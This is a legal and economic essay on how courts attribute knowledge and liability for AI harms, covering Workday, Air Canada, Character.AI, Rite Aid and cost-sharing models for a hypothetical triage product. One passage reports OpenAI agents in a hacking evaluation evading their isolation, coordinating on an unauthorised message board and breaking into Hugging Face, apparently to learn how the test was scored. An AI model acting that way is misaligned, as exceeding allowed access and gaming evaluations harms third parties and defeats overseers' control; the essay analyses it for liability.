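A company may also store a fact in a database that no employee has read. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis discusses such companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a person who relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis argues by analogy that a company's algorithms can be part of its mind. He is concerned that a company could otherwise escape liability by replacing an employee with software, because no human would have had the guilty thought.

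Suppose the integrator's monitoring software flags a run of missed heart attacks and sends an alert to an inbox that nobody opens. If an employee assigned to watch for such errors had noticed them, the company would have known about them. It seems reasonable to say that the company also knows when its software detects them in that employee's place.

The analogy is weaker for raw data. Clark and Chalmers had in mind a notebook that its owner constantly consults and trusts, whereas nobody consults ten million lines of triage logs. Treating a company as knowing everything in its logs would also make every large company nearly omniscient.

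AI agents cause a different difficulty, because the user may never have had access to the fact. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. *Operational Agency* treats the user's general instruction as providing no evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. That is right about one innocent request, but it would be less convincing after the tenth if the user had seen where the earlier reports came from.

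### A score for how easily a company could have found out

Raw data might count as knowledge if the company could get the answer out of it quickly and reliably. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, turns this idea into a formula. Each way of checking a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *t*/*t*\*) × (1 − *e*)

Here *t* is how long the check takes, *t*\* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the chance of an error somewhere in the process. Errors can arise when the system retrieves records, a model summarises them, or the summary is verified.

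In a toy simulation, Perrier treats a company as knowing a fact if its best available check scores at least 0.7. Suppose the integrator could run its product on old cases of heart attacks in women and count the misses. The check takes 2 minutes and the reference time is 60 minutes, so the speed part of the score is 1 / (1 + 2/60) ≈ 0.968. If the three error rates are 5%, 2% and 3% and the errors are independent, the chance of no error is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.903. The score is 0.968 × 0.903 ≈ 0.87, so by Perrier's standard the integrator knew about the misses.

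The score depends heavily on the reference time. With a reference time of 2 minutes instead of 60, the same check scores only 0.45. Even with 60 minutes, a check with these error rates scores below 0.7 if it takes more than about 17 minutes. But few people would excuse a company for skipping a 20-minute check that could reveal that its product misses heart attacks. Perrier lets both the reference time and the threshold vary with the context, which avoids this problem but leaves a court to choose the numbers that decide the case.

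Another problem appears in Perrier's simulation of two imaginary companies, each with 62 documents, in which employees use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. One company searches by keyword and the other uses a language model. On the question meant to represent wilful blindness, the company with the language model scores 0.83 and the one with keyword search scores 0. So a company that kept a useless search tool in order to stay ignorant would get the same score as one that couldn't have known. Perrier suggests that a regulator could treat reliance on such a poor search as a deliberate choice. Perrier also proposes measuring a company's overall capacity to learn important facts and counting a low capacity as evidence of negligence. That may work, but a low score could then either excuse a company or count against it.

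A high score doesn't by itself prove deliberate avoidance. It measures how easily the managers could have found out about the fault, but *Global-Tech* requires that they thought the fault was highly probable and acted to avoid confirming it. A large company could run thousands of easy checks on any given day, and it skips most of them because nobody thinks of them.

The score could still help once there is other evidence. One of Perrier's examples is a data scientist who notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial and proposes a simple statistical test. Her manager, afraid the test might threaten the drug's approval, tells her to keep to the original plan. Her warning is evidence of what the manager believed, and the order is a deliberate act. The score mainly takes away the excuse that the test was too expensive, which isn't plausible if the test would have been quick and accurate.

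### Rite Aid didn't ask

From at least 2012 until 2020, the American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When the system found a match, it alerted staff, who might follow or search the customer, order them to leave, or call the police. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company in a complaint of never testing whether the system worked (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the allegations (Zboraj, *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*).

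Rite Aid bought the technology from two vendors. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentifying people. Rite Aid didn't ask whether anyone had tested the product. Over one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single face in more than 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. In another incident, staff called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". An internal presentation that argued for expanding the programme listed "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance" as the only risk.

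The system also recorded a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally left it out, so employees usually had to decide whether to confront a customer without knowing the score.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid knew about the false matches before it turned to the second vendor, and again didn't ask for test results. It also kept no accurate records of how alerts turned out.

Rite Aid probably was not wilfully blind when it signed with the first vendor. Vendors disclaim accuracy so routinely that signing such a contract hardly proves that Rite Aid believed the system was inaccurate. By the time of the second vendor, Rite Aid had good reason to expect errors. But failing to ask about them is an omission, and *Global-Tech* requires deliberate action, so recklessness is the better description on these facts.

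The FTC didn't have to establish what Rite Aid knew, because it charged the company with an unfair practice, which was using the technology without reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company can't defeat that charge by proving that it didn't know. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation* adds that the company must stop using any similar biometric system whose risks it can't control. The FTC brought the case only against Rite Aid, although the vendors were better placed to test their products.

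### Why a company might prefer not to look

If the law punishes companies more for faults they know about, it may give them a reason not to look for faults. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company pays more for harm from a fault it knew about than from one it didn't.
2. A test can turn an unknown fault into a known one, and it leaves records that a victim's lawyer may obtain.
3. Once the company knows, it must either pay to fix the fault or accept the higher liability.
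4. A company that doesn't test usually pays little for its ignorance.
5. So a company that cares only about its costs will often do better not to test.

Suppose the integrator's managers think there is a 30% chance that the triage product has a serious fault, which would cost patients $4 million in total. A test would cost $100,000 and a fix $1 million. If the integrator releases the product without knowing of the fault, it expects to pay only $500,000, because most patients will be unable to prove their cases. If it releases the product knowing of the fault, punitive damages and better evidence raise this to $3 million.

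| Choice | Expected cost to the integrator |
|---|---|
| Don't test | 30% × $500,000 = $150,000 |
| Test, and fix any fault | $100,000 + 30% × $1 million = $400,000 |
| Test, and release the product anyway | $100,000 + 30% × $3 million = $1 million |

The integrator saves $250,000 by not testing, and patients bear most of an expected loss of $1.2 million. Punishing known faults more harshly wouldn't change this. Raising the cost of knowingly releasing a faulty product from $3 million to $30 million would worsen only the last row, which the integrator wasn't going to choose anyway. The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't help either, since it requires a high probability and 30% isn't high.

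The numbers are invented, and the fourth premise is the most doubtful. Failing to test can itself be negligent, and companies also test because they want their products to work, because customers ask for results, and because a good result is useful evidence if someone sues. These motives are strong for faults that customers notice but weak for faults that look like ordinary bad luck, such as one that causes a few extra missed heart attacks at each hospital. The argument is most convincing for faults that look like bad luck.

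### Making ignorance expensive

The obvious reply is a duty to test, with a penalty for companies that don't. If regulators catch one in four companies that skip the test, the fine must exceed $1 million before testing becomes the cheaper choice for the integrator. A company can also satisfy a vague duty with a test that it expects to pass, much as the old-fashioned company in Perrier's simulation could say that it had searched its documents. So the duty works best for dangers that regulators can name beforehand, such as poor performance on particular groups of patients, and does little about faults that nobody has thought of.

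A court could also draw an *adverse inference* from missing records, presuming that they would have hurt the company's case. American federal courts usually allow such an inference about lost electronic records only when a party had to preserve them for a lawsuit and lost them to keep them from the other side. The inference would therefore be a good answer to a manager who forbids written results only if a law required the company to make the record, as some current bills would. Perrier would partly address this by treating the release of a high-stakes system without any validation as evidence of recklessness.

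A gentler idea is to *protect test results that a company discloses*, so that a victim can't use them to seek punitive damages. American courts already treat repairs similarly, since a victim generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. Suppose disclosure keeps the integrator's liability at $500,000 even though it knows of the fault. Testing and releasing the product anyway then costs $100,000 + 30% × $500,000 = $250,000, which is still more than the $150,000 for not testing. Protection alone therefore wouldn't persuade this integrator to test, unless hospitals acted on the warning and claims fell. It could also let a company avoid punitive damages for a fault that it could have fixed cheaply. Protection makes more sense alongside a duty to test, and only for a company that tells its customers and fixes what it reasonably can.

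The remaining reply is *liability without knowledge*. If the integrator had to pay the full $4 million whether or not it knew of the fault, not testing would cost it an expected $1.2 million, compared with $400,000 for testing and fixing, so it would have a financial reason to find out. Of the four replies, only this one makes ignorance expensive without requiring anyone to specify the right test or prove what the managers were thinking.

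Liability that doesn't depend on what a company knew solves only part of the problem. A patient must still prove that a fault in the product injured her, and the integrator's own test results may be her best evidence. An integrator that expects to pay only the claims patients can prove therefore still has some reason not to write the results down. This kind of liability needs record-keeping duties, with an adverse inference against a company that breaks them.

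### Directors and officers whom nobody told

Directors are a long way from the test results, so they can often say truthfully that they didn't know. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires them to make some effort to find out. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court applied this duty to the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead.

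The same reasoning would apply to the board of a triage company that never discussed missed heart attacks. Perrier adds that directors have a weaker excuse for not knowing what the company's own systems could have found in milliseconds. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages normally go to the company, not the patient. Shareholders also have to prove bad faith, and a board that set up a mediocre reporting system and paid some attention to it will usually win.

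American law holds some company officers criminally liable without requiring proof that they knew of the offence. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse was infested with rodents. He said he had delegated the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for a minor offence under the food and drug laws, because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so, but not by showing that he didn't know the details.

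This is harsher than the British test of reasonable steps, and it risks convicting someone who did a fairly good job. Park was fined $250, which made that risk easier to accept than a prison sentence would have. The same statute covers medical devices, so if American regulators classed the triage product as a device and its sale broke the statute, the head of the integrator could be guilty without having heard about the missed heart attacks.

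## When courts hold the vendor, the deployer or both responsible

John Park was guilty because of the position he held, regardless of what he knew about the rodents. Courts can similarly judge an AI company by the part it played rather than by what it knew. They can ask whether it took over a decision for another business, answered the public in its own name, supplied a component or ran the system itself.

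Most American rulings so far decide only whether a lawsuit may continue. When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A plaintiff who survives this stage hasn't proved those allegations yet, and many cases settle before the plaintiff has to.

### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use recruiting software from the vendor Workday, and that every one of them turned him down. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and had his rejection by 1:50. He sued Workday in 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

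American discrimination statutes bind employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. On that basis, Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead in July 2024, although the company said it was only a software vendor (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). A firm that takes over a job employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, must obey the same law as the employer. An appeals court had applied this principle in 1982 to an outside firm that ran a retirement plan and calculated lower benefits for women. Lin saw no reason why that firm should have escaped liability if it had instead sold the employer a machine that did the same calculations.

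Not every vendor becomes an agent this way. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet program has no part in the choice. Mobley alleged that Workday's software, by contrast, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary vendor that sells a screening tool it knows will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy the tool don't know this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor isn't an agent, the statutes don't cover it. Apparently nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination, although the vendor had planned it. Lin called this "the very gap that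 the agency theory is intended to address".

A rejected graduate could still sue the employer for *disparate impact*, which narrows the gap. This claim covers practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even without intent. But under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, courts can award compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. The employer might therefore owe back pay while the vendor that designed the screen owed nothing.

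Mobley's surviving claims are also for disparate impact. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted to exclude anyone. Mobley argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, had already held that awareness isn't enough to show intent. So wilful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge, wouldn't have saved those claims either.

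### 1.1 billion applications and 15,000 plaintiffs

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in to one lawsuit (the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Lin reasoned that they share one central question, whether the AI disadvantages older applicants. The certification is preliminary and only meant that the court would notify people who might want to join.

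Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. That figure counts every rejection, including those of younger applicants and those by employers that never switched the AI on, though people have since cited it as the size of the case. A little over 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

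A June 22, 2026 ruling weakened the vendor's position under California law. Workday argued that an agent's liability should depend on its customers' liability. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held instead that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. A plaintiff therefore doesn't have to win against each employer first. Applicants in other states may also be able to rely on California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin rejected an attempt to add a claim that Workday's use of the same tools to hire its own staff made it liable as an employer in its own right.

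Plaintiffs have found it harder to get evidence than to find a legal theory. Workday tests its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs can't have the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data and results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They advise other companies to set up their bias testing in the same way. An integrator that wanted to keep a bad result about missed heart attacks out of court could follow that advice, which would be much safer for it than telling testers to write nothing down.

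The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over the employers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday for the data. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could take in millions of people. Its filings, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, make several points:

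- There is no evidence that the AI scored most of the 15,000 people at all.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on, and its recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

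The last point is weak, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. It is more useful to compare older applicants with younger ones where the AI is turned on, to see whether the older ones do worse. The plaintiffs have to make that comparison, but they can't do it without knowing the applicants' ages.

Workday also argues that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held. Lin disagrees, and Workday has asked for permission to appeal. If it won, the age claim would fail even if Workday were every employer's agent. Lin will hear the November motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, or that Workday is in fact anyone's agent.

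### Controlling an algorithm that nobody can inspect

Under the common law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate, so it is hard to see how the employer controls them. If it doesn't, Workday would be an independent contractor outside the statute.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even when the employer leaves the screening of applicants to it. Congress didn't define "agent", and the Supreme Court gives undefined legal terms in such statutes their common-law meaning. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the federal employment regulator's guidance on AI hiring, which it withdrew in 2025, or on judges deferring to regulators' readings of unclear statutes, which they no longer have to do. Under the *Restatement (Third)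 of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law by legal scholars, the principal must have a right of control but doesn't have to use it. A client can't dictate a lawyer's professional judgment, for example, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Chang concludes that an employer keeps enough control over Workday because it can cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results and overrule them. The paper's term for handing over the screening while keeping this control is "Functional Control Inversion".

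Cases are harder when the product only recommends. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule a low score, because the score then works as a rejection, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. As evidence, plaintiffs could use statistics on who gets interviews or the vendor's advertising about how much screening time it saves.

Chang's account of control seems too generous. Someone who buys a spreadsheet program can also cancel it, reconfigure it and ignore its results, so by this standard employers control nearly all the software they use. The theory then depends entirely on whether the employer delegated a decision. That was Lin's main question too, but relying on it alone makes the theory look less like ordinary agency law than Chang suggests. The Restatement also describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent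 owes the principal loyalty, as a lawyer does a client. It is odd to say the same of a company that sells one product to more than 11,500 organisations, many of which compete for the same applicants.

The test for recommendations also makes a vendor's liability depend on recruiters it doesn't supervise. Workday could be one company's agent but not another's, even if both use the same product with the same settings. This helps Workday's argument that a group lawsuit would be unmanageable because a court would have to judge agency job by job.

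Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers did not arrive at their similar definitions independently, although Chang treats them as independent and finds their agreement reassuring. California finished its regulations in 2025, after Lin's 2024 ruling, and Mobley's lawyers had good reason to repeat a theory that had already worked.

The usual practical objection is that agency liability would cripple the software industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and that vendors and employers can share the cost through indemnity clauses. The comparison with staffing agencies is convincing, but the point about indemnity clauses is less so for small employers, which usually have to accept the vendor's terms.

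Treating vendors as agents is a good reading of statutes that include the words "any agent", especially since Lin's hypothetical vendor would otherwise escape liability. Agency is less promising as a general theory of AI liability. Even Chang accepts that it doesn't cover a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and run, because no employer has delegated anything to that developer.

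Plaintiffs have other options against vendors that only make recommendations. In January 2026, job applicants sued one such vendor, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law governing companies that compile reports about people. Chang thinks the applicants' lawyers chose this law because Eightfold leaves it to recruiters to reject applicants.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

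A company that talks to the public through AI has a weaker defence than Workday. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him the discount.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Kirsten Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

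*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous for an argument that the airline may never have made explicitly. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was suggesting "in effect" that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was still just a part of Air Canada's website (2024 BCCRT 149, quoted in an email by Low, 2024).

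Hedley (2024) warned in an email that *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. No other court has to follow it. The tribunal also didn't impose strict liability. It found that the airline had been careless, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case.

A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling may be overturned on appeal. If it stands, Google's liability could be large, although Schneier's figure of 16,000 wrong summaries a second is too high because it assumes that every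 search produces a summary.

An American court was more sympathetic to the argument that users can check. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, without a trial, after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a man named Walters, who sued for defamation. As Chang recounts, the journalist had written the prompt and realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the journalist wasn't fooled, whereas many people who glance at a search summary will never check it.

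Schneier, a security expert, concludes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. If a company would be liable for what its human writers say, it should be liable for what its AI says. Otherwise it would have a reason to replace the writers with AI. This seems right as a rule about who answers to the public, but the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so the program can't legally be the agent. The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't need to find an agent.

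The courts in the airline and German cases did not have to consider a chain of suppliers. Moffatt claimed only against Air Canada, and nobody asked whether another company had built the chatbot. In the German case, Google was both developer and deployer.

### Google's part in Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* did raise the question of whether a supplier further up the chain could be liable. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power to the app and knew that it was dangerous.

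Under product liability law, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself is defective. It is also liable if it took a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. A company that sells sound steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder, but it might be if its engineers helped design the ladder.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker and for aiding the app's maker. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, on terms they didn't publish. No court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google's part in it was large enough to make it liable.

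Conway's ruling still gives future plaintiffs a way to sue companies other than the one whose name is on the app. But Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. Most integrators only pay for access to a model, and the model's developer could argue that it supplied a sound general-purpose component and played no part in designing the product. The rule also has the awkward effect of exposing a developer to more liability if it sends engineers to help a hospital vendor test its product for missed heart attacks than if it only sells access to the model.

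### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR, an independent evaluator, described the episode in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

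California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that it was serious but not that the company broke the law. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

OpenAI built the agents, ran them and designed the test, so it has no integrator or customer to blame. The laws against hacking are the obvious ones to use, but they fit the case badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and California's statute requires that the person act knowingly. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well on a work assignment, a court could attribute the employee's intent to the company. But the law doesn't recognise an AI agent as a person with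 intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Wilful blindness doesn't solve this, because it can replace knowledge but not intention. A company could therefore escape criminal liability when its software does something that would be a crime if its staff did it. Some current bills address this problem.

California's allegation, as reported, avoids it by focusing on foreseeability and safeguards, which are questions about care. OpenAI was testing hundreds of isolated agents on hacking, and an attack on the wrong target is among the first things one would expect to go wrong in such a test. OpenAI could answer that nobody expected the agents to find a way to organise, but Dennis Thompson argued that executives who plead ignorance can still be responsible if mistakes of that kind were probable.

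### What the triage patient could use

The woman whose heart attack the triage product ranked at level 4 could try each of these routes, but most of them would get her only part of the way:

| Route | How far courts have gone | Use to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor as agent (*Mobley*) | The claim may proceed | Little, because it depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes |
| Deployer's own statement (*Moffatt*, Google in Germany) | Liability, from a small-claims tribunal and a German court | Good, if the hospital's own chatbot had told her she could wait |
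| Component supply (*Garcia*) | The claim could proceed, then the parties settled | Some, if the developer helped design the triage product |
| Developer as operator (*California v. OpenAI*) | No ruling | None, because the developer didn't run the product |

Calling the integrator the hospital's agent wouldn't by itself make the hospital pay for the integrator's carelessness. As Chang explains, the Restatement generally makes a principal pay for an agent's wrong only if the agent is an employee, and some courts require much more control for employment than for ordinary agency. The plaintiff's better argument against the hospital is still that its duty is non-delegable.

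Courts have come closest to fixing responsibility when the injured person dealt directly with one company and that company blamed its software. They have also shown that a plaintiff can sometimes bring a claim against a company further up the supply chain. Of these American claims, however, only *Benavides v. Tesla* has produced a finding of liability, and in that case the manufacturer sold the car and the driver-assistance system together. Courts have done much less to give plaintiffs access to evidence. Mobley still can't see Workday's bias tests, even though he has a workable legal theory, thousands of fellow plaintiffs and a favorable ruling on agency.

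In the triage case, a developer that had only sold access to its model, under a contract full of warnings about medical use, would have a good chance of getting out of the case before anyone examined how the model was trained.

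## How liability rules change what each firm spends on safety

If a developer expects to get out of the triage case before anyone examines how it trained the model, it has little financial reason to train the model more carefully. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how liability changes spending on safety. Their models suggest that when several firms split a loss, each usually spends too little on preventing it, even if together they cover the whole loss.

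### The best amount of care

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) defines the best level of care as the one that minimizes the total cost of precautions and accidents. In one of his examples, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the risk from 15% to 10%, which saves 5 on average. High care isn't worth it, because it costs another 3 but only cuts the risk to 8%, which saves another 2.

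The same idea works for several firms. Let *x*ᵢ be what firm *i* spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given what all the firms spend, and *L* the loss if it happens. Society wants the lowest value of

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ + *p*(*x*)*L*

Each firm should therefore keep spending until its last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−(∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ)*L* = 1

Here ∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ is the change in the risk per extra dollar that firm *i* spends. It is negative because spending lowers the risk. But a firm that will pay only a share *s*ᵢ of the loss, and that considers only its own costs, stops when

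−(∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ)*s*ᵢ*L* = 1

If a firm bears a third of the liability, it stops spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent about $3 of harm, because $2 of that saving would go to the other firms.

This approach assigns a monetary value to a patient's injury and leaves out fairness, which Shavell says he omits for convenience, not because it is unimportant. It also assumes that firms are calculating and care only about their average costs. Those assumptions fit a company better than they fit a nurse who has four minutes to make a decision.

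### Three precautions for the triage product

Suppose that if nobody takes care, there is a 10% chance that the triage product will cause a $10 million loss, such as twenty missed heart attacks at $500,000 each. The expected loss is then $1 million. Each firm can take one precaution:

| Firm | Precaution | Cost | Cut in risk | Harm prevented on average | Share of the loss at which it breaks even |
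|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model on medical cases | $200,000 | 4 points | $400,000 | 50% |
| Integrator | Check the product on different groups of patients | $120,000 | 3 points | $300,000 | 40% |
| Hospital | Review how nurses use the product | $50,000 | 2 points | $200,000 | 25% |

In this invented example, each precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If all three firms act, they spend $370,000 and leave a 1% risk, which adds $100,000 of expected harm, for a total of $470,000. The example assumes that the precautions catch different errors, so the cuts in risk add up.

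Which firms act depends on the rule:

| Liability rule | Firms that act | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | $1,000,000 |
| Strict liability in equal thirds | Hospital | $850,000 |
| Strict liability on the developer alone, no contracting | Developer | $800,000 |
| Strict liability, 50% integrator, 30% hospital, 20% developer | Integrator and hospital | $670,000 |
| Negligence, but courts can't observe the developer's testing | Integrator and hospital | $670,000 |
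| Negligence, and courts can observe all care | All three | $470,000 |
| Strict liability on the developer alone, costless contracting | All three | $470,000 |
| Each firm pays the full loss | All three | $470,000 |

The totals count the cost of care and the expected harm to patients, whoever ends up paying.

### Shares that can't add up

If the three firms split liability equally, the developer would spend $200,000 on testing to save $133,000, so it wouldn't test. The integrator would spend $120,000 to save $100,000. Only the hospital would gain, because its $50,000 review would save it $67,000.

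Choosing better shares helps, but no split can get all three firms to act. The developer needs to bear at least 50% of the loss before testing pays, the integrator 40% and the hospital 25%, which adds up to 115%. The best split gives the developer about 55% and the integrator about 45%. Both then act but the hospital doesn't, and the total is $620,000.

The economist Bengt Holmström found the same difficulty in teams whose members divide what they produce. A member who gets a third of the earnings gets only a third of the value of any extra effort, and so is tempted to let the others do the work. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* explains why no sharing rule can fix this. To have the right incentive, each member must gain a full dollar from every extra dollar the team earns, but a team that shares exactly what it earns has only that one dollar to divide. This argument covers only shares that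 change smoothly with output, and Border gives a more careful proof for the rest.

Holmstrom (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that somebody outside the team has to run a scheme that does "not balance the budget", so that the total the members receive or pay need not equal what the team produces or loses. Compensation law normally does balance the budget, because the firms' payments add up to the patient's loss.

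### The cheapest cost avoider

One response is to place the whole loss on one party instead of dividing it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose work in the 1960s and in a 1970 book started the modern economics of accidents, proposed choosing the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

In the triage case, the hospital seems to be the firm that can reduce risk most cheaply. It pays $25,000 for each percentage point of risk it removes, compared with $40,000 for the integrator and $50,000 for the developer. But if the hospital alone is liable, only the hospital takes precautions, and the total cost is $850,000, no better than when the three firms share liability equally. Making the developer alone liable lowers the total to $800,000, because its precaution prevents the most harm, even though it costs the most.

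Shavell explains that the idea of the cheapest avoider is useful when either party could eliminate the risk alone. If one could do so at a cost of 10 and the other at a cost of 20, only the first should act. The idea is misleading when several parties should take precautions, as in most AI supply chains. For example, a hospital can't test how a model was trained, and the developer can't monitor how nurses use it.

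### Negligence and hidden care

Negligence law avoids the problem of shares because a careful firm pays nothing, while a careless one may owe the whole loss. Under the formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the loss times the size of the loss. The developer's testing costs $200,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent.

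Suppose the integrator and the hospital are careful. If the developer skips testing to save $200,000, the risk is 5% and it expects to pay $500,000 in damages, so it tests. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three are careful and the total is $470,000. Since nobody was careless, the patients bear the remaining $100,000.

This requires a court to know how careful each firm was and how careful it should have been. Courts can't observe some kinds of care, and Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. Testing is partly like that, because a court may see a report that the developer tested the model but be unable to tell how hard anyone looked for errors. If the developer can get away with a superficial test, it will save its $200,000, and the total will rise to $670,000.

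Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how large the loss was and who caused it, not how careful the firm was. A developer that has to pay for every accident will therefore test properly even if nobody is watching. This incentive works only if the firm bears enough of the loss. Negligence can motivate every firm, but only to take precautions that a court can observe.

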